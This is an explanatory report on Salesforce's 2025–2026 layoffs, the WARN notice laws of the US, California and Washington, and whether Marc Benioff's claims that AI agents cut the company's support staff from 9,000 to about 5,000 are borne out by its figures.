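# Salesforce's 133 job cuts of August 2026 and Marc Benioff's claim that AI reduces the need for staff

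## Salesforce, its AI agents and the notices US law requires before layoffs

In early August 2026 Salesforce, a San Francisco software company, notified California and Washington state that 133 jobs there would end on 5 October. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the company's third round of layoffs that year. Salesforce gave no reason in either notice and did not mention artificial intelligence (AI), according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026). Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has said for more than a year that AI lets the company work with fewer people. Judging that claim requires knowing what Salesforce sells and what US law requires employers to disclose about layoffs.

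### What Salesforce sells

Salesforce, founded in 1999, sells customer relationship management software, which businesses use to find buyers, close sales, run marketing campaigns and answer complaints. It also owns Slack, a workplace messaging service, Tableau, which turns data into charts, and MuleSoft, which connects a company's separate computer systems. Salesforce's *FY26 Annual Report* (2026) lists revenue of $41.5 billion, up 10% on the year before, and 83,334 employees on 31 January 2026. Fiscal 2026 ran from 1 February 2025 to 31 January 2026, so the August 2026 layoffs fall in fiscal 2027.

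Salesforce's customers rent its software by subscription. For the main sales and customer-service products, a business usually pays a regular fee per "seat", meaning each employee who logs in. A customer may hold anywhere from one paid subscription to hundreds of thousands. Much of Salesforce's income therefore depends on how many office workers its customers employ. A customer that hires a hundred salespeople buys a hundred more seats, and if it later lays them off, it can drop those seats when its contract comes up for renewal.

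An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to take several steps towards a goal. If a customer asks for a refund, an agent might look up the order, check the seller's refund policy, make the payment and update the customer's record. Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building and running such agents. A business that buys it can give its agents access to live company data, set rules for them and let them act through Salesforce's applications. Salesforce says Southwest Airlines' customer service agent resolves a fifth of the airline's 20 million yearly requests on its own. Salesforce also uses Agentforce in its own customer support.

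Salesforce put Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, meaning what current contracts would bring in over a year, at $800 million at the end of fiscal 2026, 169% more than a year earlier. The figure had passed $1 billion by May 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Salesforce Lays Off 86 Employees across MuleSoft, Marketing Cloud* (2026). The $800 million is equal to only about 2% of the company's yearly revenue, nearly all of which still comes from older subscriptions.

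Agents also put those older subscriptions at risk. If software answers a fifth of an airline's requests, the airline may need fewer support staff and therefore fewer seats. New rivals are a second risk. Salesforce lists "AI-native" companies among its competitors, and their automated products may bypass the workflows that its own software runs. Investors have taken these risks seriously. At the time of the August notices, Salesforce shares were down roughly 27% for the year, in a sell-off that traders nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's term for software that customers rent online.

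Benioff has a motive to overstate how much agents reduce the need for staff. When he says publicly that they let Salesforce employ fewer people, he is describing the benefit that Agentforce customers pay for and telling nervous investors that the company gains from the technology they fear. His claim may still be true, since a company that builds agents is also likely to be among the first to use them heavily.

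### When an employer must file

Much of what outsiders know about where Salesforce cut jobs comes from WARN notices. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give workers 60 days' notice before a mass layoff or the closing of a workplace, so that they have time to look for other work or retrain. California and Washington have stricter laws, which apply in addition to the federal one.

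eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the detailed federal rules. The law covers businesses with 100 or more employees, not counting part-timers, who for this purpose include anyone who has worked there for less than six of the past twelve months. A mass layoff means that a site loses at least 50 jobs within any 30 days, and that those jobs make up at least 33% of its staff. The percentage does not matter if the site loses 500 or more jobs. It also does not matter if the employer shuts a whole site or a distinct unit within one, as long as at least 50 jobs are lost.

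An employer that splits a layoff into small batches may still have to give notice. It must look 90 days back and 90 days ahead and add up cuts that were each too small to require notice, unless it can show that they had separate causes. If the total reaches the threshold, the employer must give written notice to the affected workers or their union, to a state agency and to the chief elected official of the local government at least 60 days before the first job ends.

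The 33% test exempts many layoffs at large offices. Salesforce's August layoffs included 74 jobs at its San Francisco headquarters. Those jobs would make up 33% of the staff only if the site had about 224 employees or fewer, and Salesforce is the city's biggest private employer. Unless the company was closing a whole unit, federal law alone probably required no notice there.

Under California's rules, as described in the state Employment Development Department's *Layoff Services WARN*, an establishment that has had 75 or more employees at some point in the past year must give notice if it lays off 50 or more people in a 30-day period, whatever percentage of its workforce they make up. It must also give notice if it closes or moves its operations 100 miles or more, however few people that affects.

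Washington's own notice law took effect on 27 July 2025, and Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Senate Bill 6106* (2026) contains the wording in force since March 2026. The law covers employers with at least 50 employees in the state and counts 50 job losses in 30 days as a mass layoff, even if they are not all at one site. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw concludes in *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026) that layoffs at several sites may count together. This matters for a company with offices in both Seattle and Bellevue. The Washington Employment Security Department, which receives the notices, still gives the threshold in its guidance as 50 workers at a single site, which is narrower than the statute.

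| | Federal law | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more employees | 75 or more at the establishment | 50 or more in the state |
| Mass layoff within 30 days | 50 or more at one site and at least 33% of its staff, or 500 or more | 50 or more at one establishment | 50 or more in the state |
| Minimum notice | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Must the employer give a reason for the layoff? | No | No; from 2027 it must disclose AI or automation as a cause | No |
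| Must it state whether the layoff involves relocation or contracting out? | No | No, though a long-distance relocation itself requires notice | Yes, both |

### What the notice must contain

Federal law requires the employer to give the address of the site, a contact person, the dates of the cuts, whether they are permanent, and the job titles with the number of workers in each. The employer must also name any unions and state whether senior staff have the right to take the jobs of junior colleagues. It can instead send the state a shorter notice with only the site, the contact, the date of the first cuts and the number of workers, if it keeps the rest on file.

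California requires layoff notices to list the affected job titles and the number of people in each. Since 1 January 2026, employers must also state whether they will arrange services for the laid-off workers through the local workforce board, through someone else or not at all (California Employment Development Department, *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act*, 2026). Washington also requires the workers' names and addresses, which the state keeps confidential, but the rest of the letter is public. In November 2025 the Washington Employment Security Department (2025) began posting employers' letters online; before then, readers had to file a public records request. Job titles are often the most informative part of a notice because they show what kinds of work a layoff affected. KIRO 7's *Salesforce to lay off 59 employees in Seattle and Bellevue*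 (2026) listed software engineers, marketing staff, product managers and technical support among the Washington cuts.

As they stood in August 2026, none of the three laws required an employer to explain why it was cutting jobs. The federal rules require a reason only when the employer gives less than 60 days' notice or postpones the layoff. California's statute defines a layoff as a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work", as the bill text on CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows, but the employer does not have to state which of the two applies.

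Washington comes closest to requiring employers to give a cause. They must state whether a layoff results from, or will lead to, relocating the work or contracting it out. Salesforce answered no to both in August. Those answers don't rule out AI as a cause, because a company that hands its employees' work to its own software has neither relocated the work nor contracted it out.

A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis of a bill, SB 951, that existing law did not specifically require employers to identify layoffs driven by AI or automation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026). If a layoff is due wholly or in substantial part to AI or other automation, the employer will have to disclose how many jobs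 that accounts for, which tasks it will automate and with what type of technology. New York already asks employers about automation on its WARN form. Neither California nor Washington asked Salesforce such a question in August, so the fact that its notices there didn't mention AI is not evidence either way about AI's role in the layoffs.

### What a notice leaves out

A WARN notice is a poor guide to the size of a company's cuts. Each one covers particular workplaces in one state. A US company can close a foreign office without a notice because the federal law does not apply abroad. Layoffs below the thresholds don't require one either. Contract workers employed by another firm do not count, even if they worked on site for years.

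The law also does not require notice when a company shrinks by not replacing people who leave voluntarily or by leaving new positions unfilled. It applies only to "employment loss", which excludes resignations, retirements and dismissals for misconduct, and nobody loses a job when a vacancy goes unfilled. These omissions matter especially for AI. If agents took over part of a support team's work, the easiest response for an employer would be to stop hiring replacements, and no WARN notice would record it.

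A notice can also overstate how many people will lose their jobs. The employer files it about two months ahead, using the best information available, and someone on the list may find another job in the company before the layoff date.

Suppose a software company with 10,000 employees decides to cut 400 jobs. Over a year, it lets 100 people leave without replacing them. It lays off 150 in India and Ireland. In the United States, it cuts 55 jobs at its San Francisco office, 45 in Washington state, and about ten in each of five other states. Only the San Francisco layoff is large enough to require a notice, so the public sees one notice for 55 jobs, about one in seven of the total cut.

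Salesforce's layoff notices in California cover only some of its job cuts. In June 2026 it gave notice of 86 layoffs there, but the same round also cut jobs in Washington state and outside the United States, according to Outlook Business. NDTV Profit's *AI Paradox* (2026) counted three Salesforce notices in California between September 2025 and June 2026, for 262, 51 and 86 jobs. None dates from January 2026, when the company cut what press reports described only as "fewer than 1,000" jobs.

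## 2023 to August 2025: cost cuts, then the claim that AI does half the work

Salesforce began its current run of layoffs in November 2022 and attributed the early rounds to over-hiring and costs. Benioff started to connect staffing with AI in December 2024. For most of the following year, he talked about hiring fewer people and moving existing staff to new jobs, while denying that AI would cause mass layoffs.

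### Layoffs to cut costs

The largest round came in January 2023, when Benioff told staff that the company would cut about 10% of its workforce, or as many as 8,000 people. He wrote in his email that "we hired too many people leading into this economic downturn we're now facing" (Bove, 2023, *Salesforce cuts 10% of staff in layoffs*). The workforce had grown from about 49,000 in January 2020, according to KQED, to close to 80,000 by the end of 2022.

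In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Salesforce listed lower operating costs and a better operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, among the aims of its restructuring. It expected the restructuring to cost up to $2.1 billion, including up to $1.4 billion for departing employees and further costs for giving up office space.

Activist investors, who buy shares in a company to press its managers for changes, wanted higher margins too. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Activists should sail away from their doomed attack on Benioff’s Salesforce*, criticised the campaign and named five firms behind it: Third Point, Elliott Investment Management, Starboard Value, ValueAct and Inclusive Capital. BNN Bloomberg reported that Starboard had announced its stake in October 2022, arguing that Salesforce was worse than its peers at turning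 growth into profit. But Sonnenfeld and Tian date most of the pressure to the six weeks before 1 March 2023, after Benioff had announced the 10% cut. The campaign is therefore a better explanation for the company's later attention to margins than for the January layoffs.

Salesforce soon started hiring again, saying in September 2023 that it would take on more than 3,000 people, according to RTTNews' *Salesforce Reportedly To Cut 700 Employees* (2024). In January 2024 it cut about 700 jobs, roughly 1% of staff. The Wall Street Journal's *Salesforce Laying Off 700 Workers in Latest Tech-Industry Downsizing* (2024) described the cuts as a way to focus spending on growth and raise margins. The company still had about 1,000 open positions, which SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce reportedly lays off 700 employees following recruiting push* (2024) cited as a sign that it was moving money between areas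 more than shrinking.

Salesforce cut about 300 more jobs in July 2024. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company, "like any healthy business", kept checking whether it had the right structure to serve customers and pay for growth. *Salesforce slashes hundreds more jobs, rattling investors* (Ford, 2024) described the cuts as part of a wider effort by technology companies to control costs after years of rapid hiring.

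In February 2025 Salesforce cut more than 1,000 roles while recruiting salespeople for its new AI agents. The company declined to comment, and Ford could not establish which divisions lost jobs (*Salesforce cutting 1,000 roles while hiring salespeople for AI*, 2025). An unnamed source told Ford that affected staff could apply for other jobs inside the company. Two months earlier, the chief operating officer, Brian Millham, had told investors that Salesforce still had to meet its profit commitments even with a hit product, and that it was looking everywhere for efficiencies to fund new investment.

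Salesforce may well have made the February cuts partly to free up money for AI. Cutting a marketing job to pay for someone who sells Agentforce could be called an "AI layoff", and so could giving the marketing work to an agent, but only the second would support the claim that AI reduces the need for staff. Nothing reported at the time showed that agents had taken over the work of the people who left in February.

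Salesforce's operating margin kept rising. On the earnings call of 26 February 2025, the finance chief, Amy Weaver, reported a margin of 33% for fiscal 2025, up 2.5 percentage points, and forecast 34% for the next year, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. That measure excludes some costs, including restructuring charges.

### From a hiring freeze to "30% to 50% of the work"

Salesforce introduced Agentforce in the third quarter of fiscal 2025 (August to October 2024), according to its *Schedules of Selected Environmental and Employee Metrics*. That October, it put the product on its own help site, where customers ask for technical support.

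Benioff set out his staffing plans in *Marc Benioff, Salesforce Founder* (2024), an episode of Harry Stebbings' podcast 20VC released on 9 December. "We're not adding any more software engineers next year," he said, because Agentforce and other AI tools had made the engineering teams more than 30% more productive. He also said "we will have less support engineers next year because we have an agentic layer". He planned to add 1,000 to 2,000 people in sales to explain the new products to customers. Asked about the next five years, he said the company would "probably be larger", according to Martin (2024) in *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff*.

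He gave more detail nine days later in another podcast, Fortune's *Agentic AI is a ‘new labor model, new productivity model’* (2024). About 9,000 of the company's 75,000 employees worked in support, he said, and some were telling him they were less busy. He was wondering whether to move 1,000 to 4,000 of them to other jobs, mostly in sales. He said the hiring freeze had come from the head of engineering, who ran a team of about 13,000 and had asked for no new engineers in the coming year's plan.

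Benioff was sometimes less definite about the hiring freeze. On The Logan Bartlett Show, another podcast, he said that Salesforce was "seriously debating" it and that "maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year" in engineering, according to ITPro's *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’* (2025). On the February earnings call, he was firm again, saying "we're not going to hire any new engineers this year". An analyst had asked how much labour agents could replace, and Benioff answered by describing Salesforce's own plans. These included "rebalancing" some support staff into sales and marketing and, he hoped, enlarging the sales organisation by another 10% to 20%. He did not mention the job cuts that Bloomberg had reported three weeks earlier.

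The first concrete numbers came from Robin Washington, who had replaced both Millham and Weaver as chief operating and financial officer. "We have reduced some of our hiring needs," she told analysts on 28 May 2025. Shein (2025) reported in *Salesforce 'Reduced Some Hiring Needs' With AI* that the company had moved about 500 customer service workers to other roles that year and expected to save $50 million annually, or about $100,000 per person. Since those workers were still on the payroll, the saving presumably came from not hiring other people for the jobs they moved into. Entrepreneur reported from the same call that Salesforce was hiring fewer engineers, a weaker claim than hiring none.

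On 26 June 2025, Bloomberg published an interview in which Benioff told Emily Chang, host of its programme The Circuit, that "AI is doing 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce now." He pointed to functions including software engineering and customer service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce CEO Says 30% of Internal Work Is Handled by AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce chief Marc Benioff says AI now does up to half* (2025) quoted him as saying that people could now "move on to do higher-value work".

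In July he argued that this would not put people out of work. At AI for Good, a United Nations summit, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him about predictions that AI would devastate white-collar employment. "Maybe they have AI I don't have," Benioff replied, according to ITPro's *‘Humans must remain at the center of the story’*. With the AI he had, he said, "it's not going to be some huge mass layoff of white collar workers"; he called it "a radical augmentation of the workforce". Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with the company's software, reported that he also denied AI was behind layoffs at Salesforce.

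In a Financial Times opinion article on 10 July, Benioff went a little further, writing that some jobs would disappear, new ones would emerge, and Salesforce was already being "radically reshaped". According to *Marc Benioff says AI is radically reshaping Salesforce* (Ma, 2025), he said that the company had redeployed thousands of employees, that 51% of its first-quarter hiring was internal, and that engineering hiring was "largely" on pause. Six weeks earlier, Washington had counted only 500 redeployed support workers. Both figures could be right if most of the moves were in other departments or if Benioff counted over a longer period, but he gave no breakdown.

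### What the 30 to 50% figure measured

Benioff did not define "work" in the Bloomberg interview, and Salesforce did not explain the number afterwards. Goldman (2025), in *The new CEO flex*, asked spokespeople at Salesforce, Google and Microsoft how they had arrived at such percentages and what they counted as work done by AI, but all declined to give details. Malvika Jethmalani, a workforce consultant, told her that companies had no common framework for measuring this and might count lines of code, completed tasks, hours saved or business results.

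Reports differ on which departments the figure covered. PYMNTS's *Salesforce Says AI Is Doing 30% of Its Coding and Customer Service* limited it to engineering, coding, support and service, while SiliconANGLE applied it to all the work at the company. According to Benioff's numbers from December 2024, engineering and support had about 22,000 employees combined, less than a third of the total. If AI did half the work in those two departments and little elsewhere, its share across the company would be far below half.

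Benioff came closest to explaining the 30% to 50% figure when Kahn (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass*, asked him what it looked like in practice. He gave two examples. In support, AI agents and human staff had each held about a million conversations with customers over six to nine months. In sales, AI agents could follow up with potential customers whom nobody at Salesforce had ever had time to call back.

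The support example does produce a figure of 50% if each conversation counts as one unit of work, since AI agents handled half of them. But Benioff said in the same answer that support costs had fallen by only 17%. Costs likely fell by less than half because the agents cost money to run and probably handled the quicker questions. Some customers may also have asked an agent something they would never have raised with a person.

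In the sales example, no employee was calling back the 100,000 neglected leads, so an agent that does so increases AI's share of the company's work without taking tasks from salespeople. It may even create jobs if some of those leads become customers who want to talk to a human.

Benioff wrote in the Financial Times that AI produced 25% of engineering's net new code in the first quarter, which is below the range he gave. The share of code AI produces is also a poor guide to the labour it saves. Google said that AI generated more than 30% of its new code, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, estimated that engineers had become about 10% more productive, based on hours saved each week.

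If software had taken over even 30% of the existing work at Salesforce, the company should have needed far fewer people or produced far more. Its headcount shows no such drop. The table combines year-end counts from Stock Analysis' *Salesforce, Inc. (BVL:CRM)* with the latest count from Salesforce.

| 31 January | Employees | Change over the year | Events in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73,541 | +30% | Pandemic hiring |
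| 2023 | 79,390 | +8% | 10% cut announced in the last month |
| 2024 | 72,682 | −8% | Most of that cut carried out |
| 2025 | 76,453 | +5% | Agentforce launched |
| 2026 | 83,334 | +9% | "30% to 50%" claim; purchase of Informatica |

The only fall in headcount came before Agentforce existed. The last row is harder to interpret because it includes employees who joined with Informatica, a data management company, and extends five months past August 2025. The table has no count from the months around the June claim, but Benioff was still describing Salesforce as "a 75,000 person company" in late July, as he had in December. Output did not jump either. In February the company had forecast revenue growth of 7% to 8% for the year, slightly slower than the 9% of the year before.

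Benioff said jobs were shifting between departments, which can happen while total headcount stays steady. Outsiders could not check this because they lacked yearly counts for engineering, support and sales. His own figures for engineering do not settle the question either. In January 2026 he called engineering headcount "mostly flat" at about 15,000, according to ITPro, but that was 2,000 more than the figure he gave in December 2024.

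### What the evidence supported in August 2025

By August 2025 there was reasonable evidence that AI had slowed hiring in support and engineering at Salesforce. Washington had told analysts this on an earnings call, where false statements carry legal risk, and had given figures for the workers and money involved. The reported fall in support costs was further evidence, although Benioff was the only source for it.

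There was little reason to think that AI had caused the layoffs. Salesforce had attributed the 2023 cuts to over-hiring and the July 2024 cuts to its structure, and press reports linked the other rounds to margins and new spending. According to the Daily Herald's *Automation comes for tech jobs in the world capital of AI*, the company cut about 8,000 roles in 2023 and 1,000 in 2024, so most of the losses came before it had agents that could replace staff. Automation could plausibly have influenced only the February 2025 round, and nobody outside the company knew which teams that round had affected.

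The 30 to 50% claim should not have changed that judgement much. It was probably true of some count of tasks, but it did not measure how many people Salesforce could do without. Benioff himself was telling interviewers that he could not see how AI would replace whole workforces. He told Kahn that "the humans are not going away" because the models were not accurate enough.

But when Kahn asked in that interview whether people in customer support were moving to other roles or Salesforce was shrinking the workforce, Benioff did not say whether the support team had become smaller. He said he was "constantly moving people around" and turned to the layoffs that other executives were predicting. A month later he said on a podcast that he needed "less heads" in support, which Burleigh (2025) called a change of tune.

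## September 2025: 4,000 fewer support jobs and "I need less heads"

The podcast was an episode of The Logan Bartlett Show, *Marc Benioff (CEO, Salesforce) Predicts Half of Conversations Will be With AI* (2025), released on 29 August. In it, Benioff said Salesforce had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and he credited AI agents for the reduction.

### What Benioff told Bartlett

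Benioff said AI agents and human support staff had each held about 1.5 million conversations with Salesforce's customers over the same period. Customers gave both about the same satisfaction scores, which he found "stunning". According to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, he said he had been able to "rebalance" the support team and shrink it by 4,000 people "because I need less heads".

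He compared this with a year earlier, when a customer who called Salesforce would have reached one of 9,000 people around the world. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that he did not find the change "dystopian". "This is reality, at least for me," he said.

The Daily Herald's article on Salesforce and automation made the remark sound harsher by following the "less heads" quotation directly with Benioff's comment that "this is the most exciting thing that's happened" in nine months. The longer quotations in ITPro and Burleigh include a sentence between the two, about an "omnichannel supervisor" that helps agents and human staff work together. Benioff seems to have been more excited about that arrangement than about the job cuts.

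Benioff also said agents were doing sales work nobody had done before. Over 26 years, Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million leads (people who had shown some interest in buying) because it had too few staff. An agent was now calling back everyone who got in touch and having more than 10,000 conversations a week, according to Morgan in *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division*.

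These two sales figures are hard to reconcile. A backlog of 100 million over 26 years means Salesforce ignored an average of about 74,000 leads a week, seven times as many as the agent was talking to. People who never answered the agent may explain some of the gap, but the 100 million may also be too high. On an earnings call on 3 September, five days after the podcast, Benioff put the backlog at "maybe somewhere between 20 and 100 million people", according to the transcript from Salesforce (2025). The lower figure is about 15,000 leads a week, much closer to what the agent was handling.

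He was just as vague on that call about the size of the support team, saying it had been about 6,000 people, or 7,000, or 8,000, "or 9,000, whatever the number is". If the team had 6,000 people before Salesforce introduced the agents, it lost 1,000 jobs rather than 4,000. The figure of 9,000 is more likely, because Benioff had also given it in December 2024, well before he had any reduction to announce. But he is the source both times, and he does not seem to have been quoting exact staff records.

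### Layoffs, unfilled vacancies and transfers

A company can cut 4,000 jobs from its support team by laying people off, by not replacing people who leave voluntarily (attrition), or by moving people to other jobs in the company, which leaves total headcount unchanged. Of these, only layoffs put people out of work against their will.

Several reports described the loss of 4,000 support jobs as layoffs. CRN's *Salesforce Q2 Earnings* described Salesforce as "letting go of 4,000 employees", and FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps* referred to the 4,000 people who lost their jobs. Salesforce told SFGATE that it had not laid off 4,000 workers, according to *Salesforce tries to soften the blow of AI's job theft*.

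A Salesforce spokesperson said in a statement to several outlets that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases and that "we no longer need to actively backfill support engineer roles", meaning hire replacements for people who leave. The spokesperson added that Salesforce had moved "hundreds of employees" to areas such as professional services, sales and customer success, the department that helps clients use what they have bought. The published statement does not mention layoffs.

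Another spokesperson, Annie Vincent, told the Daily Herald that the reductions affected the company's global workforce. Some came from vacancies that Salesforce had left open, she said, and some from employees who had found other jobs in the company using Career Connect, an internal tool that alerts them to openings that fit their skills. When the newspaper asked how much layoffs and attrition had each contributed, Vincent replied that the company continuously assessed its structure and would "rebalance as needed". A spokesperson sent GeekWire the same sentence when it asked about layoffs in Washington state. Vincent also declined to say how many people Salesforce employed in San Francisco, where local reports had put the number at 10,000 in 2024.

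Salesforce's statements do not explain how most of the 4,000 support jobs disappeared. "Hundreds" of transfers should mean fewer than 1,000, and the finance chief, Robin Washington, had counted about 500 in May. Benioff wrote in July that Salesforce had redeployed "thousands", but he was describing the whole company. If the support team really started at 9,000, at least 3,000 of its jobs must have gone in some other way.

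Attrition could account for many of the lost jobs, but probably not all. Benioff said in a December 2024 interview, about eight months before the podcast, that around 9,000 people worked in support. Losing 3,000 of them by attrition in that time would mean an annual rate of about 45%. Some call centres lose staff that fast, but it would be unusual for engineers who support business software. The rate would be lower if the decline began before December, and Morgan notes that Salesforce never clarified the period.

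Some of the remaining jobs may have gone in February 2025, when Salesforce cut more than 1,000 roles in departments it did not name. Benioff may also have counted contract workers in the 9,000. Salesforce could have ended their contracts without laying off its own employees.

SFGATE's report does support the company's account of transfers in general. Ruth Hickin, Salesforce's vice president of workforce innovation, said the company was filling about half of its open roles with existing employees, close to the 51% Benioff had given for the first quarter. Hickin's figure covers all departments, though, so it could be just as high even if hardly any of those employees came from support.

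### The layoffs Salesforce filed that week

In the week after the podcast, Salesforce gave notice of 262 layoffs in San Francisco and 93 in Seattle and Bellevue, all to take effect around 3 November. It also planned to cut more than 30 jobs in Ireland, according to Semjonova in *Salesforce Lays Off 350+ Employees Across San Francisco, Washington State, and Ireland*. Readers could easily take these layoffs for part of the 4,000 support job cuts.

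The San Francisco notice, however, covered 161 jobs in technology and product, 97 in general administration and four in sales and distribution, and Semjonova concludes that these layoffs were probably separate from the 4,000. Her conclusion is reasonable but not certain. One executive, Srini Tallapragada, ran both engineering and customer success at Salesforce, so the company may have counted some support engineers as technology staff. Salesforce did not tell GeekWire which roles it was cutting in Washington, and GeekWire could not establish whether they were connected to the support team.

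Layoff Tracker, a website that draws on official state records, lists a WARN notice from Salesforce for 93 employees in Washington, dated 2 September. GeekWire reported that the company had notified the state's Employment Security Department. Semjonova also wrote, mistakenly, that Salesforce had not filed a WARN notice in Washington because the layoffs there involved fewer than 100 people.

Salesforce probably had to file that notice only because of Washington's own law, which had taken effect five weeks earlier. GeekWire, using LinkedIn data, put the company's staff in the Seattle area at more than 3,000. The 93 people laid off were about 3% of that, far below the federal threshold of 33%.

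Layoff Tracker shows three Salesforce notices for 2025, covering 508 people. The third was for 153 jobs in San Francisco that ended on 25 April, which fits the timing of the February round. Even if all 508 had worked in support, they would be only about an eighth of the 4,000. The notices therefore fit the company's denial that it laid off 4,000 people, at least in the United States. But they don't rule out large layoffs in support, because the team was spread around the world.

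The company's accounts suggest it was planning more layoffs than the notices showed. Salesforce reported $36 million in restructuring charges, which cover severance and office closures, for the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and did not expect significant further charges in the near term, according to Semjonova. Three months later, its forecast implied about $330 million for the full year. Washington told analysts on the September call that the company's new profit forecast included "additional restructuring charges".

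For its 2023 layoffs, Salesforce expected to spend up to $1.4 billion on as many as 8,000 departing employees, or about $175,000 each. At that rate, $330 million would pay for roughly 1,900 departures. The true number would be lower if part of the money went on offices, and higher if many of the people worked in countries where severance costs less. Salesforce still seems to have expected well over the 400 or so departures that the press knew about in September. The charge does not show how many of them were in support.

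### How Benioff answered his critics

The podcast drew objections within days. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that a former employee accused Benioff of lying and wrote in a widely shared LinkedIn post that Salesforce's AI was "not ready for primetime". Other observers pointed to ServiceNow, a rival software company that had kept its headcount steady even though its AI agents handled 75% of support queries. Others expected Salesforce to end up like Klarna, a payments company that relied heavily on AI for customer service and then reportedly had to ask marketing, engineering and legal staff to answer the phones.

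The former employee's charge is hard to assess because, in the part Mitchell quotes, the employee judges the product but gives no figures that contradict Benioff's. The ServiceNow comparison is more useful. If one company's agents can handle most queries without the company shrinking its staff, good agents do not automatically lead to a smaller team. Team size also depends on how managers decide to use the time the agents free up.

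Mark Murphy, an analyst at JP Morgan, raised a similar point on the September earnings call. He had heard software companies say they were keeping support headcount flat, but none had reported a cut of "close to 40%". He asked what was stopping the others from making similar cuts, and how much the former support staff would add to Salesforce's sales.

Benioff gave three reasons why others had not followed. The first was timing, since people overestimate what they can do in a year and underestimate what they can do in ten. The second was that executives elsewhere in the industry were saying "absolute nonsense". The third was fear, because using agents properly meant changing a company's structure as well as its software.

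In the transcript, Benioff tied the remark about nonsense to an earlier question from Kash Rangan of Goldman Sachs, who had asked whether AI would make subscription software obsolete. Benioff seems to have been defending his industry against that prediction, though Mitchell took the remark as a warning not to trust everything on LinkedIn. Benioff did not answer the objections to his staffing figures.

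Benioff did not correct Murphy's "close to 40%", which is slightly below the actual 44% drop from 9,000 to 5,000. He did not say how the people had left or over what period, and he skipped the question about sales. He did bring up the company's current restructuring, saying, "Yes, we're taking out poor performers, we do that every year." He added that it was much more important that Salesforce was becoming an "agentic enterprise", his term for a company in which people and agents work side by side. Some of that week's layoffs may therefore have been due to individual performance, but Benioff gave no numbers separating them from the rest.

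Elsewhere on the call, he made more modest claims for the agents than he had on the podcast. He said they had not "completely taken over" customer support, because language models were not fully accurate. He put their accuracy somewhere above 90% even when they used Salesforce's own data, and staff still had to handle the cases that the agents passed on.

### Do the numbers fit together?

Benioff's figures for conversations and staff are at least roughly consistent. If 9,000 people had handled all 3 million conversations, each would have had about 333. With AI agents taking half, 5,000 people handled 1.5 million, or 300 each. At 333 each, Salesforce would have needed 4,500 people for the remaining conversations, so a cut of about 4,000 is roughly what one would expect if agents had taken half of the team's work.

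This makes Benioff's account plausible, but the match depends on several assumptions that probably do not hold. One is that all conversations take the same effort. Washington said in July that support teams could now focus on "more complex customer questions" (Estrada, 2025, *Salesforce surpasses 1 million AI agent-customer conversations, says finance chief*). CRN reported that the agents were handling lower-tier cases, and an article on Salesforce's website said that they resolved "transactional queries". If the agents handled the quick questions, they did less than half of the work.

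The calculation also assumes that a person would otherwise have handled every conversation an AI agent had, which is unlikely because the agents answer at any hour and without a queue. Some conversations may also appear in both totals. Benioff said on the call that agents had resolved 77% of 1.4 million conversations, which leaves more than 300,000 that they did not resolve. Many of those customers presumably went on to talk to a person.

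Support staff also do other work. 333 conversations over nine months is fewer than two per working day. Either a typical conversation involved a technical problem that took hours to solve, or much of the team was busy with something else. Benioff mentioned that support staff also post information on the company's website. AI agents that answer customers do not necessarily reduce that work.

The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Each row gives the number of support staff Salesforce would still have needed if everyone had kept working at the old pace. The alternative values are illustrations, since Salesforce has not published the real ones.

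| Assumption | Staff needed |
|---|---|
| All conversations take equal effort, and people would have handled all 3 million | 4,500 |
| Conversations that agents take need half as much effort as the rest | 6,000 |
| Half of the agents' conversations would never have reached a person | 6,000 |
| A third of staff time goes on other work, which agents do not reduce | 6,000 |
| The last three together | 7,800 |

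Under any one of the alternative assumptions, the agents would account for a fall from 9,000 to 6,000 jobs, most of the reduction Benioff described. If all three assumptions held at once, the agents would account for only 1,200 of the 4,000 jobs. The remaining staff would then have had to work faster, let customers wait longer or drop some of their other tasks.

The periods are also a problem, because Salesforce's support team shrank while the conversations built up, rather than staying at 9,000 people for nine months and then at 5,000 for the next nine. If it shrank steadily, it averaged about 7,000 people, and each handled about 214 conversations, far fewer than the 333 in the simple calculation.

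The totals are also suspiciously round. In July Benioff told Kahn that agents and humans had each held about a million conversations, and by the end of August the figure was 1.5 million each. If agents were taking over the work, their share should have grown, but it was half in both accounts. He was probably rounding, and if so, the close match between 333 and 300 means little.

Even exact figures would not show what caused the cut. If Salesforce had first decided to shrink the support team to save money, and then steered customers towards the agents because it had fewer staff, humans would also have handled fewer conversations and agents more, and the workload per person might have stayed about the same. The similar satisfaction scores count somewhat against this explanation, because customers would probably have complained if the agents could not help them. But customers with simple problems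 tend to be easier to please, so similar scores do not prove that the agents were as good as the people they replaced.

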